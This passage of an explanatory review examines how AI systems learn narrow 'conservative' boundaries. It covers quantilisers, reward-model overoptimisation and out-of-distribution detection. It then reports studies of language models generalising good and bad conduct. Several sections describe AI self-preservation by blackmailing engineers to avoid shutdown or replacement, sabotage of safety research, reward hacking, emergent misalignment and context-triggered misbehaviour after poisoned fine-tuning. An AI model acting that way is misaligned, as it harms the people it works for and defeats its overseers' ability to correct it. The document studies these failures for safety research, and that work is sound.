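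The likelihood of the examples is 1/sⁿ. An interval of size s can slide along by s − r before it loses an example, so the combined weight of all the intervals that fit is

∫ (s − r) / sⁿ⁺¹ ds, from s = r to infinity, which equals 1 / [n(n − 1)rⁿ⁻¹]

Now consider a new burrito whose weight lies at a distance d beyond the range. Only intervals that cover at least r + d can include it along with the others. Their combined weight is the same expression with r + d in place of r. Dividing the second result by the first gives the probability that the new burrito belongs:

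P = 1 / (1 + d/r)ⁿ⁻¹

With five examples and a threshold of 95%, d can be at most about 1.3% of r. A burrito of 401 grams passes, but one of 402 grams doesn't. A threshold of 50%, which Tenenbaum treats as the natural boundary, would allow about 19 grams on either side.

The formula becomes much stricter as the number of features grows, because the probabilities for independent features multiply. A burrito that is 5% beyond the range in one feature has an 82% chance of belonging. If it is 5% beyond in each of 20 features, the chance drops to about 2%.

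Most good burritos would fall outside at least one of those ranges. Suppose a sixth good burrito comes from the same source as the first five. For any one feature, it has a one-in-six chance of having the highest value of the six and the same chance of having the lowest, so it falls within the existing range two-thirds of the time. The probability that it falls within all 20 ranges is (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. The table shows how this probability changes with more examples.

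| Approved examples | Distance beyond the range that passes at 95%, one feature | Chance that a new good case is within all 20 ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% of the range | 0.03% |
| 58 | 0.09% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 99.6% |

So a narrow boundary around five burritos would be almost useless if it depended on 20 independent features, while one around the 10,000 screwdrivers that Taylor and colleagues imagine might work well. Neither result would hold if the AI chose the examples itself. Under Tenenbaum's weaker model, the probability that a case at distance d beyond the examples belongs to the category is e^(−d/σ), where σ is the expected size of such categories, which the designer has to supply. At a 95% threshold, the learner can go about 5% of σ beyond the examples, however many it has seen. Further approvals can extend the range of the examples but can't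 shrink this margin.

The formula also correctly excludes poisoned burritos. None of the five approved burritos contains ricin, so r is zero for that feature, and any amount of ricin makes the probability zero. But the same thing happens with any harmless feature that didn't vary. If all five burritos came wrapped in the same brand of foil, the formula would also give a sixth wrapped in a different brand a probability of zero.

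Random examples may also include mistakes. One burrito wrongly approved at 900 grams would widen the range sixfold, and Find-S would never narrow it again. Murphy's summary includes a version of Tenenbaum's model that can treat a distant example as an error if dropping it shrinks the range enough to outweigh the low probability assigned to errors. A designer who uses this version has to choose that probability too.

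### Measuring the space far from the examples

Researchers in computer vision have a related problem, since a camera will eventually record objects from classes that were missing from the training images. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, consider a classifier trained on pictures of dogs, birds and frogs. A common method separates dogs from the rest with a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side of it, however far that is from any known dog. A raccoon on that side counts as a dog. To limit this, they define open-space risk as

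open-space risk = (volume of accepted space far from the known examples) / (total volume of accepted space)

and train the classifier to keep both this risk and its errors on the training data low. Their own method adds a second flat boundary behind the dogs, so that it accepts only a slab of space between the two.

This comes close to what Yudkowsky asked for, because it penalises a rule for accepting unfamiliar cases, whether or not those cases have labels. But the designer has to decide what counts as far. In the number game, the risk can be measured by counting numbers instead of volume. If "far" means more than 5 away from every approved number, 76% of the odd numbers up to 100 are in open space, while the other three rules have a risk of zero. If it means more than 1 away, the risk is 56% for the odd numbers from 3 to 19, 43% for the primes and zero for the bare list. Scheirer and colleagues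 would ideally define open space as everything outside the true class, but they point out that this restates the original problem. They present their formula as one possibility among several.

One-class classification learns from the approved examples alone. A typical method estimates how densely the examples fill each region and accepts a new case wherever the density is above some threshold. But Tenenbaum points out that choosing the threshold in a principled way also requires negative examples, because the right value may vary by many orders of magnitude between concepts. A designer could set it so that 99% of the approved screwdrivers pass, but then the system would reject 100 of the 10,000 that people had approved, and the 99% would still be arbitrary. Learning from positive examples alone also doesn't guarantee a closed boundary. According to Scheirer and colleagues, the linear version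 of one popular method accepts everything on one side of a flat surface.

### Which features count

All these definitions depend on which features the AI uses to describe a case. If it records shape and weight but not chemistry, a burrito with a milligram of ricin in it may lie in the middle of the approved examples. The guarantee for the most specific rule doesn't help, because ricin can't be a condition in any candidate rule.

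Any measure of distance has to weigh features against each other, so recording the right ones isn't enough. Suppose one burrito is a centimetre longer than an approved one, and another is the same length but contains the milligram of ricin. If the AI measures length in centimetres and ricin in grams, the longer burrito is 1 unit away and the poisoned one only 0.001. If it measures ricin in micrograms, the poisoned burrito is 1,000 units away. Tenenbaum's formula avoids this problem because it compares each distance with the range of the examples, but it doesn't determine which features to include.

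Including every feature doesn't work either. Taylor and colleagues consider one system that makes screwdrivers and another that tries to distinguish them from the approved originals. If the first system can't reproduce the originals' exact shades of paint, the second can always tell the difference, and no new screwdriver passes. They suggest reducing each example to its most important features and requiring new objects to resemble the examples only in those. But methods that do this usually keep the features that vary most among the examples. The amount of ricin is zero in every approved burrito, so such a method would probably discard that feature.

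For their sandwich example, Taylor and colleagues sketch another way to choose features, by keeping those that help the AI predict what it will observe after various actions. Moving the camera would expose the printed picture, so the chosen features should distinguish it from a real sandwich. The same method might detect ricin if the AI could predict what happens to people who eat it. The method could still fail if the AI fed itself false observations that matched those from a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest allowing only features that change slowly as a possible fix, but they say the approach needs more work.

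Several choices of features may be legitimate. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* argues that a good category has to capture some statistical structure in the world, but that there can be more than one. A sailor may have good reason to group dolphins with fish because both live in water, although most modern biologists have little use for that category. Similarly, a burrito made by a nanomachine might resemble the approved ones in its ingredients but be made in a completely different way. Whether it falls inside the boundary depends on whether people care about the process, which we can't learn from the five burritos.

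### What the designer has to supply

"Narrow but not too narrow" has a precise meaning once designers have chosen the features, the candidate rules and their priors, a model of how the examples arose, and how much worse a false positive is than a false negative. In some cases, there is then a proof that the boundary admits nothing it shouldn't. No formula in this literature determines all of these design choices.

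Taylor and colleagues' doubt therefore seems justified. If the examples are random draws and the true rule is among the candidates, the smallest rectangle and Tenenbaum's model both approach the true boundary as examples accumulate, but they disagree most when there are few examples. The smallest rectangle starts out narrow and widens as new cases arrive, while Tenenbaum's model, if its threshold isn't strict, starts out broad and narrows. An AI with only five approved burritos would have to rely on whichever definition its designers had chosen.

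## Does a narrow boundary hold when the AI searches for cases that pass?

Whichever definition the designers choose, the boundary will probably let a few bad cases through. Suppose a boundary admits a billion burrito recipes, ten of them poisonous. An AI that picks recipes at random will serve poison about once in 100 million burritos. An AI that searches for the cheapest recipe will serve poison every time if that recipe is one of the ten.

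Yudkowsky raises this problem in Arbital's article on conservatism. He writes that if people rely on conservatism to restrain a powerful search, it becomes a "mission-critical component" and can't have loopholes. Otherwise the nearest unblocked strategy problem recurs among the permitted cases, and designers who exclude the cheapest poisonous recipe may get the second cheapest. He thinks the central idea of conservatism might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but that even a simple, narrow concept might include some dangerous cases, which enough optimisation pressure would find.

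### Excluding suspicious winners

As a possible repair, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could exclude a case as exceptional if no other case inside the boundary has the special property the search is looking for. Suppose the AI wants a burrito that costs less than ten cents, and only one of the billion recipes inside the boundary does. The AI would reject that recipe even though it passed every other test. If thousands of recipes cost less than ten cents, the AI could use one of them.

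This runs into a problem of self-reference. Any burrito the AI plans to make has the special property that the AI plans to make it, so a careless version of the rule would exclude everything. Yudkowsky points this out but doesn't solve it.

The winner of a search is usually the only case with the top score. If that were enough to exclude it, the AI would then have to exclude the runner-up for the same reason, and so on until no cases were left. The designers would therefore have to decide how far ahead of the others a case must be to count as exceptional, and a search might then settle on a bad case just below that threshold.

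### Counting bits of unnaturalness

Taylor's approach was to limit how much a search can change the odds. In her proposal, the AI first learns a distribution b, which gives the probability of each possible burrito if people go on making them as they did the approved ones. The AI then makes burritos from some other distribution, d. Its "bits of unnaturalness", k, depend on the burrito whose probability has increased by the largest factor:

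k = log₂ of the largest value of d(B) / b(B)

No burrito is then more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would naturally be. Let c(B) be the harm that burrito B does, which can be zero but not negative. The expected harm is

Σ d(B) c(B) ≤ Σ 2ᵏ b(B) c(B) = 2ᵏ × (expected harm of a natural burrito)

The designers don't need to know c, so the limit also covers poisons that nobody has thought of.

One way to use the measure is to sample natural burritos and keep only those the AI can make. If the AI can make a natural burrito with probability p, this restriction multiplies the probability of each remaining burrito by 1/p, which amounts to log₂(1/p) bits. The table uses an assumed rate of one deadly burrito per trillion natural ones.

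| Share of natural burritos the AI can make | Bits of unnaturalness | Highest possible risk per burrito |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 2 | 4 in a trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 | Certain death |

The last row shows how the protection can fail. If the only burritos an AI can make are ones that would almost never arise naturally, all of them might be deadly.

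Bits also add up, so ten independent burritos at 2 bits each total 20 bits, a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. If each burrito can harm only the person who eats it, the expected harm from all ten is still at most four times the natural level. The total matters when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Taylor imagines a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with either choice equally natural. Another computer happens to record the choices as zeros and ones, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The trading program could spell out a dangerous program without making any single choice more than twice as likely as usual.

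The measure also depends on how representative the approved burritos were. A reply to Taylor, *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, gives a deliberately contrived example. Cosmic rays made all the approved burritos slightly radioactive, but the extra radiation has faded by the time the AI starts cooking, so no ordinary burrito matches them. Bits of tin foil also sometimes got into the approved burritos, so the AI has learned that some metal is normal. If it fills a burrito with nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon atoms, the proportion of radioactive carbon rises to the expected level, and the burrito scores as more natural than a plain one.

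Taylor acknowledged that a limit can also be too tight. Any new way of making burritos will produce some that the old ways rarely produced, and most of these will be harmless. An AI with a tight limit might only be able to make burritos almost identical to natural ones. She saw no clear way to tell which differences were safe.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best

A quantiliser applies Taylor's limit to choosing actions. It ranks the actions a person might take by how well they serve its objective, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. With q at 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the person were choosing, so the search uses at most log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits.

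Suppose one human plan in a million is secretly disastrous and also gets the highest score. An AI that maximises its score will choose that plan every time. A quantiliser that samples from the top 1% of plans will choose it once in 10,000 attempts, and an AI that imitates people will choose it once in a million.

Taylor's paper on quantilisers, which MIRI announced in November 2015, illustrates the danger with an AI that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor and colleagues explain that a quantiliser offers the best trade-off between reward and cost when an unknown cost function assigns little expected cost to the average action but is otherwise as inconvenient for the AI as possible.

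They also say the main difficulty is choosing the natural distribution. A random action from its top 1% must be likely to do the job. If only one human plan in a trillion would cure a disease, a quantiliser needs about 40 bits of optimisation to find it reliably, and the limit on risk may then be worthless. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

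*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested simple quantilisers on three games. Each agent received a score that only partly matched what its designer wanted, along with recordings of people playing. The quantilisers imitated only the recordings with the highest scores.

| Game | Score given to the agent | What the maximiser did | Quantilisers compared with plain imitation |
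|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better when limited to the top 1%, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three games by the standard the designer cared about. But in two of the games, an agent that ignored the score and copied people did even better. The experiments were small, and their agents could only approximate a quantiliser. They support Taylor's claim that maximising a flawed score is worse than sampling from good plans, but they give little reason to think the score was worth using.

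Carey also proves that the guarantee holds if the score overrates some plans, but not if it can also underrate others by an unlimited amount. In that case, a few wonderful demonstrations can balance a few terrible ones, so the average looks fine, but a quantiliser might keep the terrible ones and drop the wonderful ones. Taylor had a similar worry that making even one burrito might change history for better or worse through a long chain of accidents. A single bit of unnaturalness would then be enough to remove all the burritos with good effects.

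### How learned boundaries fail

Adversarial examples, which are inputs that people or programs have found by searching for a classifier's mistakes, are the oldest evidence that even a good classifier needs a limit on the search. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that neural networks were vulnerable to them, and that adding many correctly labelled ones to the training data still left others to find.

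*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions two cases in which a search defeated a filter. Spammers got explicit images past detectors with crude changes, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten of the proposed methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. The second case is closer to conservatism, because those methods were supposed to recognise abnormal inputs, whatever their label.

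Unfamiliar inputs can defeat a detector even when nobody searches for them. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports such a failure in an obvious kind of detector, a one-class classifier that rejects images it rates as improbable. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, rated photographs of house numbers from SVHN as more probable than their training photographs. For one family of models, the paper shows that the problem would persist whatever values training gave the parameters. The models apparently captured low-level statistics of the images but missed what the images showed.

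The paper suggests that the fault may lie in using probability this way when an input has many dimensions. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. Yet 100 tosses would come up all heads only about once in 38,000 attempts, and would usually include around ten tails. A search for the most probable sequence would therefore return one that almost never occurs. People discussing Taylor's proposal similarly concluded that the most probable exact arrangement of atoms for a burrito would be small, cold and crystalline.

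Later detectors did better, but some still failed when the brightness of the images changed. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested whether detectors trained on CIFAR-10 could recognize images of house numbers as unfamiliar at different levels of brightness. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. One detector scored 0.947 at normal brightness, 0.995 when the house numbers were much darker and 0.312 when they were 80% brighter. Another fell from 0.913 at normal brightness to 0.296 on the darker images. The paper's own method, ROSE, stayed between 0.81 and 0.97, and the best version of an older method stayed between 0.94 and 0.99.

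So detectors can learn to handle a change their designers anticipated. But trying nine brightness settings is a very weak search, and it still made some detectors perform worse than guessing.

### Searching against a learned reward

Researchers have measured the effect of optimisation pressure most carefully in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

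Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they could easily check the true score of any answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from this model. In one set of experiments, they had a language model write n answers to a question and kept the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. As n increased, the true score of the chosen answer rose at first and then fell.

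The results fitted the formula

true score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

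According to the formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, a search with four times the KL divergence of the best one yields no net improvement in the true score.

By Taylor's measure, picking the best of 60,000 answers uses at most about 16 bits, because keeping the best of n answers can't make any answer more than n times as likely. That is fewer than the 20 bits in the burrito example, so a search can spoil a learned objective with a modest number of bits. This is consistent with her theorem, which only limits the harm to a multiple of its natural level.

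In these experiments, larger reward models and more training data led to better true scores, though training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true score at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable model didn't exploit the reward model any sooner. But nobody had trained these reward models to give low scores to unfamiliar answers, and a conservative reward model might have held up better.

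### Why a limit on average change is not enough

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence during training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, although they warned that the result might depend on their settings. They also pointed out that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

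The reason is that KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, over all the answers the new model gives. Taylor's measure uses the largest increase instead. Suppose a trusted model causes a disaster once in a trillion answers, and a new model is the same except that it causes one in every hundred. The disaster has become ten billion times as likely, which is 33 bits by Taylor's measure. The KL divergence is about 0.22 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for picking the best of 1,000 answers, so a KL limit that allowed picking the best of 1,000 would also allow the new model.

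Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large the limit on KL divergence should be. Their theory treats training as choosing the best of many random answers, using M comparisons between pairs of them. If K is the limit on KL divergence, the improvement in the true score is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Raising K above log M therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. In tests with a judge of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

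Because of the logarithm, safely doubling K requires squaring the number of comparisons. Ignoring other factors, a developer who had used 300,000 would need 90 billion. The theory also assumes that the quality of answers follows a bell curve, in which disastrous answers are no more common than superb ones. If a few answers, such as a poisoned burrito, are far worse than the curve predicts, even the recommended limit might be too high.

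### Staying close to a person the AI has only modelled

A limit on change needs a safe starting point. If an AI has to learn what a trusted person would do, its model of that person may have errors, and a search can exploit those errors too. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a remedy similar to Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent.

Suppose the AI is 90% sure that a cook never uses nanomachines, but gives a 10% chance to a model in which she uses one for 1% of her burritos. If it averages the two models, it expects her to use a nanomachine once in a thousand burritos. A search allowed ten bits can multiply this probability by 1,024, which is enough to use a nanomachine every time. A pessimistic imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Using a nanomachine therefore gets zero, which stays zero however much the search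 multiplies it. Cooking in the kitchen gets 99%, and the remaining 1% of the time, the AI asks the cook for help.

The paper describes the difference as a change of principle, from "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" to "Don't do anything I might never do". It proves that limiting KL divergence from a pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as limiting KL divergence from the trusted person. An earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), shows that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in control, a similar event remains unlikely with such an imitator in control. This result requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it.

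This conservative boundary has a proof behind it and addresses the errors a search would otherwise exploit. But the AI may keep needing a person's help, and there may be no useful policy close enough to such a cautious imitator. A limit on KL divergence can also let a search raise a tiny probability that the trusted person really would cause harm, as the disaster example shows.

### Proofs that a detector can work

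How far a designer can trust a detector of unfamiliar cases depends on its training data. Usually, the detector is trained only on familiar cases and must then recognise unfamiliar ones of any kind. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) prove that no learning method can succeed in some versions of this problem, however many examples it has. They also find conditions under which learning is possible, and argue that some practical problems meet them.

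Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, recover several of the lost cases by weakening the standard for success. The usual standard requires a number of examples that is enough for every problem of a given kind, while theirs lets the number depend on the problem. This is an improvement, but a designer who doesn't know which problem the AI faces may not be able to tell when it has seen enough examples. Garov and Chaudhuri also say that detection works reasonably well in practice, but they mean on unfamiliar data that systems encounter in use, which is an easier test than a deliberate search for cases that pass.

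Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result by giving the detector more information. Their method, Rejectron, first learns a rule from labelled examples. An adversary who knows everything about that rule then chooses a batch of new cases. Rejectron receives the whole batch, without labels, before it labels or rejects any of them.

Rejectron needs the whole batch because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it. A single poisoned burrito that resembles the approved ones may look normal, but a thousand near-copies of it look suspicious. Rejectron searches for another candidate rule that agrees with its own on all the labelled examples but disagrees on many cases in the batch. It rejects the cases where the two rules disagree, and repeats the process until no such rule remains.

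The true rule is one of the candidates and agrees with every labelled example. If Rejectron's own rule still made mistakes on many of the remaining cases, the true rule would disagree with it on many of them, and the search would have continued. Rejectron also never rejects a labelled example, so it should reject few new cases from the same source.

With n labelled examples and n cases in the batch, the share of cases that Rejectron labels wrongly is at most

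√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

except with probability δ. The same limit applies to the share of ordinary cases it rejects. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the candidate rules are. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For ranges of weight, d is 2, because no single range can include a light burrito and a heavy one while leaving out one in between. The table sets δ at 1%.

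| Labelled examples, and cases in the batch | Limit for ranges of weight (d = 2) | Limit for more flexible rules (d = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6% | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 0.9% | 20% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Cutting the limit to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules no method can do substantially better. They also tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. After training on lower-case letters, it accurately labelled a mix of both cases, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals. It still worked when the researchers filled the batch with copies of letters that the classifier had got wrong.

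The theorem sets no fixed limit on how many unfamiliar cases Rejectron may reject, and if a batch contains nothing familiar, Rejectron may reject everything. The theorem also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. If the best candidate is wrong on 1% of cases, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below 10%, give or take a constant factor.

An AI could use this method by drawing up a batch of plans before carrying out any of them. Suppose it has a million labelled plans and a million new ones, and the true rule is as simple as a range of weights. Rejectron may then mislabel about 9,000 of the new plans. If Rejectron approves 100,000 of them, up to 9% of those could be bad, so an AI that chose an approved plan at random would have at most a 9% chance of choosing a bad one. If the AI instead chose the approved plan with the highest score, the theorem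 would not rule out its choosing a bad one every time.

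## How current models extend labels to unfamiliar cases

Rejectron's guarantee holds only if its list of candidate rules includes the true one. Nobody has such a list for "acceptable conduct", so developers train language models on examples and rely on the models to extend the label to new cases. The developers build in no preference for narrow rules, so these models show what happens when the learner decides how far a label extends.

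### What a model has already read

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Pretraining may supply information that a few examples, such as five burritos, can't. Even if the fine-tuning examples never mention ricin, the pretraining text includes the fact that ricin kills people, and it uses words like "honest" and "reckless" in many situations. In Tenenbaum's terms, the model starts fine-tuning with a prior that favours categories people use.

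*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) draws on a related idea from Marks and colleagues. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A few examples of honesty about medicine might then make a model honest about law too, by selecting an honest character.

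But people also write about villains, and good conduct in familiar cases isn't enough to tell which character or rule a model has learned. Likewise, four rules still fit the seven answers in Yudkowsky's number game.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem in a test with a fictional scenario. A model learns that engineers plan to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail one of them. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, without tools such as email. They think that in the unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was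 called Claude than when it had another name.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, on average, in tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
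|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasons for resisting | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the best evidence of extension. In that data the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet the model behaved better when it had to act for itself. The model's pretraining data couldn't have described the test, because pretraining ended before Anthropic published it.

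Training models on temptations similar to those in a blackmail test improved their results on that test but not in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this difference.

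### Evidence that good conduct spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a larger experiment at OpenAI. They used a language model to write realistic conversations that call for 15 traits, such as honesty and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 fields, including health and law. They then trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and devoted 5% of the training to these conversations. They gave a comparison model the same amount of training, all of it standard.

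The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had designed or OpenAI already used, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model did significantly worse on three. The evaluations covered lying, cheating on tasks and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own.

In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. That model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose substantially, from 13.6% to 40%, but was still poor.

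The rewards seem to have caused the improvement. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original rewards had produced significant gains on seven of them. The model trained on the 15 traits also refused more often, but it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations where both models answered.

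A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. This implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have recognised some of the artificial tests, or the real conversations may simply have left less room for improvement.

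Good conduct can spread from conversation to action in smaller models too. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.6-27B a written description of good conduct and had it write its own training dilemmas. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether the AI was authorised to act. They then trained the model on its best answers.

In tests where an email agent faced replacement and could resort to blackmail, leaks or murder, the rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. The improvement was uneven. The model still chose blackmail in 9% of runs, and on a separate test of harmful requests to agents, its harm score fell only from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100. The model's good conduct in new cases also depended heavily on step-by-step reasoning, since misconduct in the email tests rose from 3.8% to 38.4% when that reasoning was switched off.

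Pairs like these could directly test whether a model detects that an instruction or permission doesn't cover a given case, but Zhang and colleagues used them for training and measured the results on other tests.

### When bad conduct spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A conservative learner would have concluded from the examples only that it should write insecure code. These models apparently learned something closer to "behave badly", which fits the same examples but also applies far beyond coding.

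Anthropic found a similar effect later that year with reward hacking, or earning the reward for a task by cheating. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information about ways to cheat and then trained them on tasks that made cheating possible. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began trying to sabotage safety work. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat could make cheating more or less common, even though none of the documents demonstrated cheating.

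Pretraining may explain why bad conduct spreads as well as good. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the spread of bad conduct to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to characters, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern increases misconduct, and suppressing it reduces misconduct. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four openly available models. Strengthening single patterns raised misconduct in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

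The patterns also seem to exist before anyone fine-tunes the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts them from models that have had no bad training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterward. The spread of misconduct may therefore be partly predictable. Soligo and colleagues, as described in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), argue that broad misconduct is easier to induce than misconduct confined to one task.

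Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces it but finds that it depends on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to stop the misconduct almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. Once the good and bad examples had similar lengths, further bad training could bring the misconduct back. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. It also warns that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that some apparent misconduct may just be loss of ability. The published percentages are therefore better for comparisons within an experiment than between experiments.

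### Cures that leave triggers behind

Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways of training a model on bad examples: mixing them with good ones, adding good training afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour as something the user wanted. In each case the model looked well behaved on standard questions but could misbehave when a question resembled the bad training data.

One of their experiments resembles the burrito problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe and contained no fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, the model gave no bad answers. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were bad. It also gave some bad answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. The model had learned to limit its bad answers to certain contexts, but these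 extended beyond fish recipes in a way a person would have been unlikely to guess.

| Model and training | Bad answers, standard questions | Bad answers, questions resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
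| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The resemblance could be as slight as a request for the answer in Python code, which was enough for the models in the second, third and fourth rows. The last row corrects the original finding, repeated in papers such as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that insecure code causes no wider problem if the user asks for it for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 misbehaved when questions came with a similar remark about preparing materials for a class, though GPT-4o barely did.

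Training GPT-4o on good chats after the bad code nearly eliminated the problem, so these fixes are useful. But developers can only test for triggers they have thought of, and bad examples that slip into a real training set are unlikely to be marked as bad.

### Controlling how far training spreads

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) try to limit what a model learns from examples that mix wanted and unwanted traits. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait. In a toy experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

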